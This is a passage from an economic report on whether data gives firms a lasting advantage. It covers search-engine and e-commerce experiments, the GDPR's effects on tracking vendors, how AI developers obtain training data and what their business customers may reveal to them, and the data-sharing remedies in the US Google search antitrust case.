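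One group had to choose a search engine and got help changing the setting. Only 1.2% of Google users moved to Bing, so the trouble of switching was not what had kept most users on Google. Another group was offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. They then had to choose again without payment, and 33% of those who had switched stayed with Bing. Two-thirds of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected.

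A third group received $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and then heard nothing more. Among those who accepted, Bing's share of use was still 66% after a week and 46% after two months. Of those who kept it, 38% said they wanted to, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or couldn't be bothered. Defaults thus worked partly because people were inattentive and partly because they got a chance to try something they had underrated.

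The extension also secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page for some of the people who had agreed to use Bing. They rated Bing's results lower, but its market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The true effect could be as large as 9 points. Allcott and colleagues used these responses in a model of the American desktop search market. In the model, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if all users knew both engines' quality and none were held back by inertia. If Google had to hand over its click and query data, shares would hardly change, because the data would improve Bing's results only a little and users respond only weakly to such improvements.

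These estimates suggest that most Google users prefer Google, and that some of its lead comes from people who have never tried the alternative. Both could be true without a large data advantage today, though data may have helped to build the quality that people prefer. The participants were paid survey-takers, better educated and better off than the average American, and the experiment excluded phones. Microsoft supplied the logs, three of the five authors had worked at its research arm, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

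Klein and colleagues say data sharing is necessary for competition in search but probably not sufficient. Allcott and colleagues simulated sharing data with Bing, which already performed well on rare queries. A newcomer like Cliqz would gain more in quality, but most users would still never try it.

### Recommendations without personal data

Online shopping links data to sales more directly. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run with Alibaba, China's largest e-commerce platform. For 555,800 randomly chosen customers, Alibaba stopped using personal data to pick the products on its home page, as a strict privacy law might require. Clicks and sales from the recommendations were much lower than among customers who still had the personalised page.

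The recommendations also became concentrated on fewer products, and niche merchants suffered disproportionately. Without data on a visitor, an algorithm does best by showing what most people buy, so a seller of left-handed scissors needs the platform to identify left-handed shoppers. Alibaba's data therefore helped small sellers compete with large ones, but it also made all of them more dependent on Alibaba.

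The experiment compares having personal data with having none, so it measures the data's total value and gives little evidence on whether a second year of a customer's history is worth as much as the first. It may also overstate the long-run loss, since a platform permanently without personal data would have time to design a better non-personalized page. The loss to Alibaba as a whole would also be smaller than the loss on the home page if shoppers who saw nothing they liked there found something through search instead.

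### Privacy law and the market for data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and restricted how firms could collect and use personal data. Many websites load code from outside vendors that place advertisements, count visitors or run other services, and some of these vendors follow people from site to site. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked the vendors on more than 27,000 leading websites in *Privacy & market concentration*. In the journal version, they report that websites used 15% fewer vendors for EU residents in the week after enforcement began. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

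A leader's share can rise while its business shrinks. Suppose a large vendor serves 80 websites and a small one serves 20. If the law leads 4 websites to drop the large vendor and 6 to drop the small one, the large vendor's share rises from 80% to 84%. Johnson and colleagues trace the higher concentration mainly to vendors that use personal data, and to the larger relative shares of those owned by Google and Facebook. Websites' requests for users' consent did not explain it. One possible reason is that websites worried about their legal position prefer a large, familiar vendor, which would give that vendor an advantage from reputation rather than data.

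The overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, though they persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators examined most closely. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that websites reduced their connections to vendors and that concentration rose. Websites serving people outside the EU reduced their connections too, even though the law did not cover those people. A study that uses these websites as an unaffected comparison group will therefore understate the law's effect.

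*The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) uses records from a company that observes shoppers on many travel websites and predicts who will buy. After the GDPR obliged the websites to ask permission, the company could observe 12.5% fewer consumers. It could follow the remaining consumers for longer, and they were worth more to advertisers on average, but the increase in value was less than the roughly 14% needed to make up for the loss.

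The explanation is that, before the law, privacy-minded people regularly deleted their cookies, the small files by which websites recognise a browser. Someone who does this looks like a new visitor each time, so ten visits by one person resemble single visits by ten people, which makes it harder to predict what genuine newcomers will do. When these people refused permission and left the data, the remaining records became clearer and everyone else became easier to predict. This externality runs opposite to the one between Ann and Ben, where each person's sale exposed the other.

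### Why the measured returns differ

Most of the disagreement over search comes from how much data each firm had to begin with. On a logarithmic curve, every tenfold difference in data produces the same difference in quality. If Google has ten times Bing's data and Bing's click-through rate is 1.3 percentage points lower, an engine with a hundredth of Google's data would be 2.6 points behind. Its next million searches would also improve its click-through rate ten times as much as they would improve Bing's. This is why a shortage of data can badly hurt a small entrant while barely affecting the second-largest firm. The figures only illustrate the shape of the curve, since nobody has measured one that covers all three firms.

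New records also help only if they concern the thing the firm wants to predict. Data on more shoes did little to improve Amazon's sales forecasts for any one shoe, but more weeks of that shoe's sales did improve them. In search, a stranger's click is useful because the stranger typed the same phrase or a similar one. At Alibaba, a customer's own history mattered because tastes vary so much that the average customer's choice is a poor guide. A firm's total stock of data is therefore a bad measure of its advantage.

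The age of data matters in a similar way. Sales of winter boots follow much the same pattern each year, so old sales data stays useful. But many searches concern recent events, and Google has said that 20% of the searches it received each day had not appeared in the previous 90 days. Last year's logs contain no clicks for a phrase people first searched this morning, though they may help with similar phrases. Chiou and Tucker suggest this as one reason they found no harm from shorter retention.

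Finally, the studies measure different outcomes. Better accuracy raises revenue only if someone responds to it. Search users pay nothing and seldom compare engines, so a one-point rise in the click-through rate persuades few of them to switch. A better recommendation at Alibaba can lead to an immediate sale, and an advertiser will pay more to reach a traveller who is likely to book. Data may therefore be worth a lot to a firm's advertisers or merchants even where users would barely notice losing it. Market share can also change independently of accuracy and revenue, as it did after the GDPR, when the largest vendors gained share even though websites used fewer vendors overall.

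### General-purpose AI

All these studies concern systems that do one narrow job and learn from records of that same job. A search engine, for example, learns to rank links from records of which links people chose. A general-purpose model learns mostly from text that people wrote for other reasons, and then does tasks for which its maker may hold no records. The curve that Allcott and colleagues fitted to Bing's clicks therefore can't be used to predict how much a legal assistant would gain from another firm's contracts, or a support system from another year of chats. None of the studies measured how much a system gains from experts' unwritten know-how.

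Klein and colleagues held the algorithm fixed to isolate the effect of data, so their experiment can't test claim C, that advancing AI enlarges an informational advantage. A test of claim C would run an older and a newer algorithm, each with 20% and with 100% of the data. If the extra data raised the old algorithm's score by 5 points, a 10-point gain for the new one would mean that better AI had made the data more valuable, while a 1-point gain would mean that it had made the data less valuable. Amazon's forecasts improved with newer models, but that improvement doesn't show whether the newer models made a long sales history more or less useful.

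Rare queries would be the best place to run such a test, because Klein and colleagues found that the larger firm's advantage was greatest there. A language model that reads and compares web pages might answer a new question without any past clicks, or learn from a few clicks what older systems needed hundreds to learn.

Klein and colleagues treat Microsoft's addition of ChatGPT to Bing in February 2023 as a rough test of whether better algorithms can overcome a lack of data. Global market shares had barely changed by September 2024. But Allcott and colleagues found a year after the change that few Google users had tried Bing, so most would not have known whether it had improved. Stable shares are therefore weak evidence about how much the data mattered.

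## How AI developers obtain data, and what their customers reveal

Developers of general-purpose AI models train them largely on public text, which their competitors can also get. If claims A and B hold for these developers, a developer with data that the others lack should build better models and stay ahead. Developers also sell to businesses that have private knowledge, and several executives now say these businesses give that knowledge away by using the models.

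### Where training data come from

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the public internet held about 300 trillion tokens of usable human writing, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to have trained on all of it by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They can train on the same text again, but they must look elsewhere for more. Public text gives no developer much of an edge, because any developer with enough machines can copy the same pages.

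Website owners have begun to restrict that copying. They can post a file asking crawlers, the programs that copy pages automatically, to stay out. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, studied the sites behind a widely used collection of web text. Full bans covered about 5% of the collection, but more than a quarter of the text from its most important and best-maintained sites. A developer that copied those pages before the ban has text that a newcomer respecting the ban lacks. But old copies lose value on subjects that change quickly, so the early developer needs permission to copy newer pages too.

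Permission to use data can be expensive. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its content. Many publishers received nothing when developers first copied their work. In *Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), Kahn, a journalist at *Fortune*, considers the media business the best example of AI developers taking data to build a competing product. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had used pirated copies.

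Much expert knowledge never appears on a web page, so developers pay specialists to write it down. A tax lawyer might write a problem about a family trust and list the points a good answer must contain. The model attempts the problem many times, a grading program scores each attempt against the list, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Mercor, a company that recruits such specialists, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 of them and paid over $85 an hour on average. A developer can keep the problems secret, but the lawyer can soon write similar ones for a competitor.

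Models can also produce training data. If a model solves a hard programming problem in 3 out of 100 attempts, the developer can run all 100 programs and train the model on the 3 that work. Repeating this over millions of problems lets developers use computing power to produce data. The method works best where a machine can check the answer, so synthetic data of this kind could not have replaced Myriad's patient records.

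A developer with a popular product also has its users' chats. When someone gets a poor answer and rephrases the question, the developer can see what the first answer lacked. OpenAI trains on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, according to BAA Atlas' *Does ChatGPT train on your data?*, a third-party tracker that last checked the terms in May 2026. Anthropic used to train on personal chats only if users agreed. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that from 25 September 2025 it would train on them unless users switched the setting off. Anthropic presumably expected the chats to be valuable enough to justify annoying some users. But neither company has published figures on how much such chats improve a model, so there is no equivalent of the Cliqz experiment for chatbots.

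### Scale without exclusive data

Data can favour large developers even if nobody has exclusive records. Economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in 2025 that economies of scale and scope in computing power, data and talent tend to concentrate the market for general-purpose models. Akimitsu (2026) summarises their argument in *Artificial Intelligence*.

Economies of scale lower a firm's average cost as it grows. Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a model and 1 cent to answer each request. A developer that receives 10 billion requests spends an average of 11 cents on each, while one that receives 100 billion spends 2 cents. A data licence priced at $60 million a year likewise costs $6 per customer for a developer with 10 million customers, but 6 cents per customer for one with a billion.

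Economies of scope arise when one investment serves several products. The same model can draft contracts, write software and answer customer complaints, and a researcher who finds a cheaper way to train it lowers the cost of all three. Training data on one subject may also improve a model's work on another.

In this argument, data are a large fixed cost, like a factory. That supports claim D, that the advantage becomes power, even if no one holds a secret. It also partly supports the rival view that capital matters more than information, because a new developer with enough money could buy the same licence, hire the same specialists and run the same automatic checks.

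### Do the firms with the most private data lead?

Google owns the most popular search engine, YouTube and Gmail, while Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. If building the best models depended mainly on private data, these two companies should be ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, which started in 2015 and 2021 with no users.

In the summer of 2026, however, concern about the power of AI developers centered mostly on OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the pair a duopoly that left business customers with too little leverage. The American government also restricted foreign access to some of the strongest models, and the two that Kahn names are Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. This evidence reflects reputation and official concern, which can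 differ from measured quality, and Google is a serious competitor. Still, it suggests that a developer can reach the front without a huge store of private data, and that having one doesn't guarantee a lead.

Thinking Machines Lab is a more recent example. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched the company in February 2025 with one of the largest first funding rounds on record. In July 2026 it released its first model, Inkling, which the company says doesn't top the standard tests but performs well across many tasks. Starting with money and experienced staff but no users, the company thus produced a respectable model in about 17 months. It has had trouble keeping its staff, however, and OpenAI has hired away several of its executives.

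Private data may have counted for so little partly because much of it is the wrong kind or hard to use. Search clicks help an engine rank links, but they teach a model very little about drafting a contract. WhatsApp messages might teach a model how friends talk, but Meta can't read them because they are encrypted. Emails could teach it about business, but training on them would risk lawsuits and the loss of customers.

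The comparison is still weak evidence against claim A because it covers only a handful of companies, which also differ in staff, strategy and spending. Google might have done worse without its data. Private data may also matter more for products than for general tests, since an assistant that can read someone's calendar and email can be more useful to that person than a cleverer one that can't. A cleaner test would require a developer to train the same model with and without its private data and publish both results.

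### Concentration further up the supply chain

Akimitsu measured concentration at each stage of the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The HHI is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500 (4 × 25²), and a monopoly scores 10,000. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce it.

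| Stage | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Production of gallium, a metal used in electronics | About 9,800 | 1.0 |

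Two firms with half the market each would score 5,000, so on this measure the use of leading models was far from the duopoly that Sacks described. But the score measures usage, and a company with a modest share of usage can have a large share of the most valuable work. Akimitsu also cites economists who warn that concentration isn't a reliable sign of market power. A firm may have a large share because it is better, and a firm with a small share may still have market power if its customers cannot easily leave.

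The gallium score reflects the dominance of one country, whose producers may compete with one another, while the packaging score reflects the dominance of one firm. A country that controls gallium can restrict exports even if no single producer could, so the gallium score is a better guide to a government's power than to a company's pricing power.

Akimitsu argues that the danger from a concentrated input is losing access to it. Suppose gallium accounts for $1 of a $1,000 component. If its price triples, the component costs only $2 more, but if supplies stop, the manufacturer may be unable to make the component. Countries that buy these inputs mostly can't use competition law against the suppliers, which are often abroad or state-controlled, so governments use export controls and subsidies.

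The paper gives no HHI for data, so the comparison between data and chips is incomplete. Public text has millions of owners, so no single owner could halt a developer's work as the sole maker of an essential machine could. But a developer that needs one company's medical records may face a supplier as dominant as any chip-packaging firm. Korinek and Vipra argue that concentration among models tends to rise. Akimitsu's figure measures present use, so low concentration today doesn't refute their prediction.

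### How a technical lead leaks away

A developer can keep its data and its model's parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) secret and still reveal much of what the model has learned, because it sells the model's answers. In distillation, a competitor sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the replies. If the original developer needed a thousand attempts at each problem to find a good solution, the competitor can start with that solution and skip the failed attempts.

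*Alex Karp was right* (Fish, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train competing ones. If exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, that would be 16 billion tokens, about 1/19,000 of Epoch's estimate for public text. A small amount of well-chosen output could therefore be valuable to a developer that is behind but has already trained on the web.

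Developers face the seller's side of Arrow's information paradox, since customers can't use an answer without seeing it. Developers' contracts restrict distillation, and some developers hide part of what their models write. When OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before replying, it hid the full working from users, including competitors, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

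Other companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so followers can study or adapt them without distillation. In Epoch AI's comparisons, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four months. That lead can be valuable in a fast-moving market, but a closed developer has to keep improving to preserve it. Claim B would then hold only for a developer that can repeat its success, or that uses its lead to win customers who find it hard to switch.

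Businesses seem willing to use the cheaper models. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) describes American companies turning to Chinese models. Nolan reports that open models accounted for 29% of the traffic through a service, run by the software company Vercel, that connects applications to many models. That figure probably overstates their share of the whole market, because companies that use such a service can switch models easily.

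The leak could also narrow if China restricts access to its models. Chinese companies make the most advanced open-weight models, and in July 2026 Kahn relayed a Reuters report that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best systems. Such limits would leave developers outside China with fewer strong models to build on, and they might fall further behind the leading closed models.

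### The reverse information paradox

The developers' answers leak to competitors, and their customers may be leaking knowledge too. In July 2026 Satya Nadella, whose company, Microsoft, is a large investor in OpenAI, published a post on X called "The Reverse Information Paradox". Arrow's seller risks giving information away in order to sell it, and Nadella argues that the buyer of AI risks giving away its own knowledge in order to use it. PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* (2026) reports his conclusion that customers pay twice, once with money and once with what they reveal.

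Suppose an insurer asks a model to price storm cover for warehouses near a harbour. The first answer is poor because the model doesn't know which of the insurer's warehouses have flooded before. The underwriter adds ten years of claims, and the answer improves. She then corrects it, explaining that warehouses with east-facing loading bays flood first. The claims were already in a database, but the rule about loading bays may never have been written down before she typed it into the chat, where someone with access can copy it.

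Nadella calls these prompts, corrections and records of the tools a system used "exhaust", and he considers the corrections especially valuable. Customers must disclose more to get better results, and over time the supplier learns a great deal about them, while they learn little about what it has learned. Nadella compares the know-how they reveal with Hayek's knowledge of time and place. He expects that if the learning flows in one direction, the economic value will go to whoever owns the systems that learn. He finds it ironic that developers claim a right to train on public data but restrict customers from distilling their models.

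Clients shared secrets with lawyers and consultants long before AI, and the law and professional reputation gave them some protection. An AI developer differs mainly in scale. A consultant who has worked for five insurers may carry a vague sense of good practice from one to another, while a developer could train one model on corrections from five thousand insurers and sell it to all of them. The support assistant that spread top agents' habits to new recruits shows that records of skilled work can be used to transfer know-how, though in that case the employer had chosen to share the records.

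Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, had made a cruder version of the complaint on the television channel CNBC on 1 July. He said that businesses were getting no value from the AI developers they paid, and that the developers would end up with their intellectual property. He called the know-how that sets a business apart its "alpha", investors' term for an edge over the market. Technical customers "want to know they own the means of production", he said, in remarks that The Stack reported and Nadella later quoted. Palantir's shares rose by about 9% that day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp claims AI companies are stealing customers' data* (2026).

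### Nadella's remedies and Microsoft's interest

Nadella wants each company to have a "trust boundary" that nothing crosses without its consent, including the exhaust. He recommends five priorities, all beginning with the letter C:

- Control: a company should write its own private tests of what counts as good work, and keep the records of how its staff use AI.
- Capability: it should have a protected environment in which models can train on its real work.
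- Choice: it should be able to carry on if any one model becomes unavailable.
- Cost: it should separate the software that assigns tasks from any particular model, so that each task can go to the cheapest one that does it well.
- Compound: the other four should together produce a learning loop that makes the company's AI more valuable over time.

The insurer could follow this advice by saving the underwriter's corrections in its own systems and using them to train an open-weight model that it runs itself. The rule about loading bays would then stay inside the company, but the insurer would have to pay for machines and engineers and might have to accept a weaker model. PPC Land points out that the post doesn't explain how a small company without engineers could do any of this.

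Microsoft has invested billions in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it sells products that match each of the five recommendations, according to The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella said he wanted to build "a multi-tenant learning system", a platform where each customer runs its own learning loop. A customer that moved its records there would depend less on a model developer and more on Microsoft. Microsoft's customers have had similar fears about Copilot, its AI assistant, which can draw on a company's email, files and chats. In a 2024 survey of data chiefs, roughly half had paused or restricted its use.

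Palantir has a similar interest. Its software lets customers use various models while keeping control of their data. After Karp's interview, the company issued a nine-point statement on "AI sovereignty", which The Next Web's *Palantir's 'AI sovereignty' manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* calls "a pitch dressed as a principle". The two companies' interests don't make their complaints false, but neither executive measured how much know-how leaves a customer or what a developer gains from it. Nadella's post also didn't change any Microsoft contract.

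### What the terms allow

A model doesn't learn permanently from a prompt, because its parameters stay the same during a chat. The insurer's information affects only the replies that draw on it. For the underwriter's rule to reach another insurer through the model, the developer must keep the chat and later train on it, the model must retain the rule, and the other insurer must ask a question that brings it out. Nadella's statement that models learn from exhaust is true only if developers keep chats and train on them, which contracts can forbid.

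Most business contracts restrict how AI developers use customers' data. OpenAI (2026) tells business customers that it doesn't train on their data by default and that they own their inputs and outputs where the law allows. Kahn found the same general policy among the leading suppliers. He adds that most large companies reach the models through a cloud service such as Microsoft's or Amazon's, and that OpenAI and Anthropic exclude this traffic even from their anonymised research on how people use their models. Some companies instead connect their software directly through an application programming interface (API), which has its own terms.

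| Product | Does the developer train on chats? | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | OpenAI keeps chats until the user deletes them, then erases them within 30 days (BAA Atlas) |
| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | No, by default | OpenAI keeps chats until the user deletes them, but Enterprise customers can set a limit of 90 days or more |
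| OpenAI's API | No, by default | OpenAI keeps data for about 30 days to detect abuse, and approved customers can ask it to keep none (BAA Atlas) |
| Claude, personal accounts | Yes, unless the user switches it off | Until September 2025, only if the user agreed (Wheeler) |
| Claude, business accounts | No, unless the customer opts in | For data from the sales software HubSpot, Anthropic also makes an exception for feedback that customers send (PPC Land) |

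The largest gap may be between what an employer's contract covers and what its employees do. If the underwriter's company has a business account but she pastes the claims into her personal account, the consumer terms apply. The exception for feedback also matters, because feedback can contain the corrections that Nadella worries about most. Typing a correction into a chat doesn't normally count as feedback, but pressing a button to report a bad answer may send the developer the whole conversation.

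#### The hidden working

Fish, who runs a data-software company, found another possible gap in OpenAI's contract. OpenAI promises not to train on "Customer Content", which the contract defines as the customer's input and the output based on it. But a reasoning model also writes out intermediate steps that the customer pays for but never sees. These steps may contain facts from the prompt and new conclusions about the customer's business. Fish compares this to a consultant who delivers a one-sentence answer and keeps the notebook. If the steps don't count as output, the promise may not cover them.

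OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* counts against this reading. It promises not to train by default on business customers' data, "including inputs or outputs", and "including" suggests that the promise covers other data too. But this web page may not bind the company as firmly as the contract does. Fish presents no evidence that any developer trains on the hidden working, and developers have another reason to keep it secret, since showing it would help competitors distil the model. OpenAI and Anthropic could each settle what the customer is owed with a one-line change to the contract, without revealing anything about their models.

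#### Partners and product ideas

AI developers can learn from customers without training on their data. Kahn found little evidence that developers take know-how from ordinary customers, but he identified "design partners" as a possible exception. These businesses test unreleased models and tell developers more about their work. Anthropic had been working with the design-software companies Figma and Canva on a design tool for Claude, and its chief product officer sat on Figma's board. After Figma concluded that the tool would compete with its products more directly than it had understood, it withdrew from the launch and the executive left its board. Figma's chief executive said Anthropic had been "not consistently candid" about the tool's scope.

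Any information that passed between them did so in meetings and a boardroom, which a promise about training data would not cover. Some investors also allege that Anthropic used data from Cursor, a coding assistant that relied heavily on Claude, to develop a rival product. They offer no proof, and several of them own shares in Palantir. A developer could see how much Cursor was buying without using its chats, and that alone suggested that coding tools would sell.

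The risk depends on the customer's business. A company that makes software with a developer's model may find itself competing with a similar product from that developer a year later. A food processor or an aircraft manufacturer has less reason to worry, because a developer such as Anthropic is unlikely to enter those industries. It could still lose some of its advantage if the developer trained a model on the customer's corrections and other manufacturers used that model, but this would require the developer to break its contract or the customer to opt in.

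A customer could test for some kinds of leakage. An insurer, for example, could plant a distinctive invented fact in its chats, such as a flood statistic for a harbour that doesn't exist, and ask later models about it. If a model repeated the statistic, the chats had probably reached its training data. The test would only detect memorised facts, though, and training can absorb a habit of judgement from thousands of corrections without reproducing any of them.

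### HubSpot's plan to pool customer data

HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, tried in 2026 to do openly what Nadella says AI suppliers do unnoticed. On 1 July it announced Contact Discovery, a feature that would help salespeople find prospects by drawing on data from HubSpot's customers. The shared dataset would hold names, job titles, employers and work email addresses, along with evidence of whether each address still worked. HubSpot said it would leave out customers' notes, deals and call recordings, according to PPC Land's *HubSpot kills Contact Discovery terms after customer backlash* (2026).

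Pooling could have helped every participant. A salesperson who learns that a contact has changed jobs could correct the record for everyone else, as one laboratory's finding in BRCA Exchange helps the others. But HubSpot would have controlled its pool, whereas BRCA Exchange is free to all. A small company could also have used the pool to find customers whom a larger competitor had spent years identifying.

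Customers who used HubSpot's data-enrichment tools would have been enrolled by default. Separate settings governed data sharing, AI training and tracking on their websites, so switching off one left the other two on (CXM, 2026). The Bing experiment showed that defaults matter when people are busy.

Opting out would also have protected less than it seemed to, for the same reason that Ann and Ben could not protect their privacy separately. Suppose five HubSpot customers each have the same purchasing manager's details, and each independently has a 70% chance of opting out. The chance that at least one shares the details is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), and they would then enter the pool even if the other four customers opted out, without anyone asking the manager.

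Two months earlier, HubSpot had announced in *Our ecosystem vision for the agent era* that outside developers could not use data obtained through its software connections to train AI, except for a single customer's benefit, and that under its terms customer data belong to the customer. Contact Discovery would have let HubSpot combine data across customers in a way it did not allow outsiders to.

HubSpot withdrew the new terms on 5 July, four days after announcing them, and promised that customers would have to opt in to any future version. The Information saw the reversal as evidence that businesses have leverage over traditional software firms. HubSpot's shares had fallen by 75% since early the previous year amid fears that AI would hurt its business, and some large customers had already used similar fears to win shorter contracts from software suppliers. In 2023 the video-call company Zoom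 also changed its terms after complaints that they allowed the company to train AI on customers' data. The outcry came five months after the terms took effect, according to Engadget's *Zoom reverses policy that allowed it to train AI on customer data*.

In both cases customers could read the terms and threaten to leave. They would find it harder to object to a use of their data that no contract mentions, or to leave a developer whose model was much better than any alternative. HubSpot's reversal covered only the shared dataset. Its separate AI Model Training setting stayed in place, so customers who don't want HubSpot to train its own models on their data still have to opt out.

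## What the Google search case found about data

In 2020 the US Justice Department and two groups of states sued Google for monopolising internet search. On 5 August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had broken the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies. He found that the company had used exclusive contracts to protect its position in general search and in the text adverts shown with search results. Google has appealed. Mehta heard hundreds of hours of testimony, including from executives at Google, Apple and OpenAI, which makes the case the fullest public record of how a data advantage works.

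### From default settings to data

Google paid phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers billions of dollars to make it their default search engine. The contracts covered the places where people enter about half of all American searches, according to *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), the judge's opinion on remedies. Each search leaves a record of what the person typed and clicked. Google uses these records at every stage, from choosing which web pages to copy to ranking the results. Better results attract more users, who leave more records. The records also help Google pick adverts that people will click, and the revenue helps pay for the next contracts.

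This is the data feedback loop of the economic models, except that Google also paid to keep the queries away from its competitors. Mehta called user data "the essential raw material for building, improving, and sustaining" a search engine, and found that the contracts had deprived other search engines of it. In Europe, Google has about 89% of search traffic, according to IT-Online's *Europe requires Google to share data* (2026), or about eight searches for every one its competitors receive combined.

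Google replied that it led because it had built the best search engine, and that it already had 80% of searches before the period at issue. It also said the plaintiffs had no evidence that any phone maker or browser developer wanted a different default. Mehta accepted part of this. He credited Google's engineers, and he blamed some of Microsoft's weakness on its failure to anticipate the move to phones. He also accepted that, even without exclusive contracts, people would stick with defaults and large search engines would learn faster than small ones. But he found that the contracts had contributed significantly to maintaining Google's monopoly.

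The judge did not have to measure how much of Google's lead came from data. Once the government proves an antitrust violation, American courts resolve doubts about the remedy in the government's favour, a rule that economists don't follow. The ruling is therefore good evidence that data improved Google's results, which supports claim A, but it is not good evidence of how much. Allcott and colleagues calculated that giving Bing all of Google's click and query data would raise Bing's click-through rate by only 5% to 6%.

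The ruling gives more limited support to claim B, that the advantage lasts. Google's data lead lasted more than a decade, but the contracts renewed it throughout that time. The trial could not show how long the lead would have lasted if competitors had been able to bid for the defaults.

### What Google must share

Mehta ordered Google to share data because an antitrust remedy should take away what a company gained by breaking the law, and he counted the extra data among those gains. The *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), which he signed on 5 December, sets the terms for six years.

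Google must first share parts of its index, or catalogue of the web. For each page, competitors get an identifying number, the address, a note of any duplicates and a marker for the type of device. They also get a spam score and the dates when Google first saw and last copied the page. A competitor could use this list to find pages it had missed, but it would still have to copy and rank them itself because the list doesn't include their text.

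Google must also share the user data behind two of its systems, GLUE and RankEmbed. GLUE draws on logs of what people searched for and how they responded to the results, and RankEmbed helps to rank pages. Google may charge only the marginal cost of sharing this data, which is the extra cost of supplying one more recipient. It does not have to share its algorithms, its ranking signals or its trained language models.

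Google must provide the user data at least twice. The court will set the exact number and frequency, based partly on how useful the data remain after privacy protection. Two deliveries in six years would help with questions people ask every year, such as how to treat a burn, but much less with news, because a log from 2027 contains no clicks on a story from 2029.

Competitors can fill some of the gaps by buying Google's search results, which Google must supply live for five years. A competitor can choose which searches to pass on, but these may make up no more than 40% of its American searches in the first year, and the limit then falls. Cliqz, the small German search engine in Klein and colleagues' experiment, classed 74% of its searches as rare. A competitor with the same mix could pass on just over half of its rare searches in the first year and would have to answer the rest itself. The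 judgment also limits what Google may keep from these searches, so that the remedy does not add to Google's data advantage.

#### Who can receive the data

Recipients must meet security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security and show that they plan to invest in competing with Google. The Justice Department and the states decide who qualifies, with advice from a committee of technical experts. The two sides disagreed over whether recipients should have to requalify every year. Google warned that a company might pass the test, collect the data and then drop its plans to compete. Mehta agreed with Google because an audit would catch such a company only after the damage was done (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025).

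### What the judge refused to order

The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. Mehta refused to order the sale because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints. He also declined to make Google show users a screen for choosing a search engine, since nobody had shown that such screens increase competition. The experiment in which only 1.2% of Google users moved to Bing when they had to choose supports him. He left Google's advertising data out of the sharing order for lack of evidence that sharing it would help competitors.

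For data, the most important proposal Mehta rejected was a ban on Google paying to be the default search engine. He expected a ban to seriously harm the companies that receive the money. He instead banned exclusive deals and limited default contracts to one year, so that competitors can bid regularly. If Google keeps winning, it will continue to collect new searches while competitors receive copies of old ones.

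The taxpayer group NTU called the remedies significantly narrower than those the Justice Department had sought and said many people saw the outcome as a victory for Google. The plaintiffs have appealed the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that without a ban on these payments, Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Dreid's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* (2026).

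### Chatbots as competitors and as recipients

No witness at the first trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Safari, Apple's browser, had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and its own Gemini app about 140 million.

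Chatbots had not replaced search engines, however. Mehta found that people still used search engines to reach particular websites and to shop. Google's American searches had risen by 1.5% to 2% since it added AI summaries to its results.

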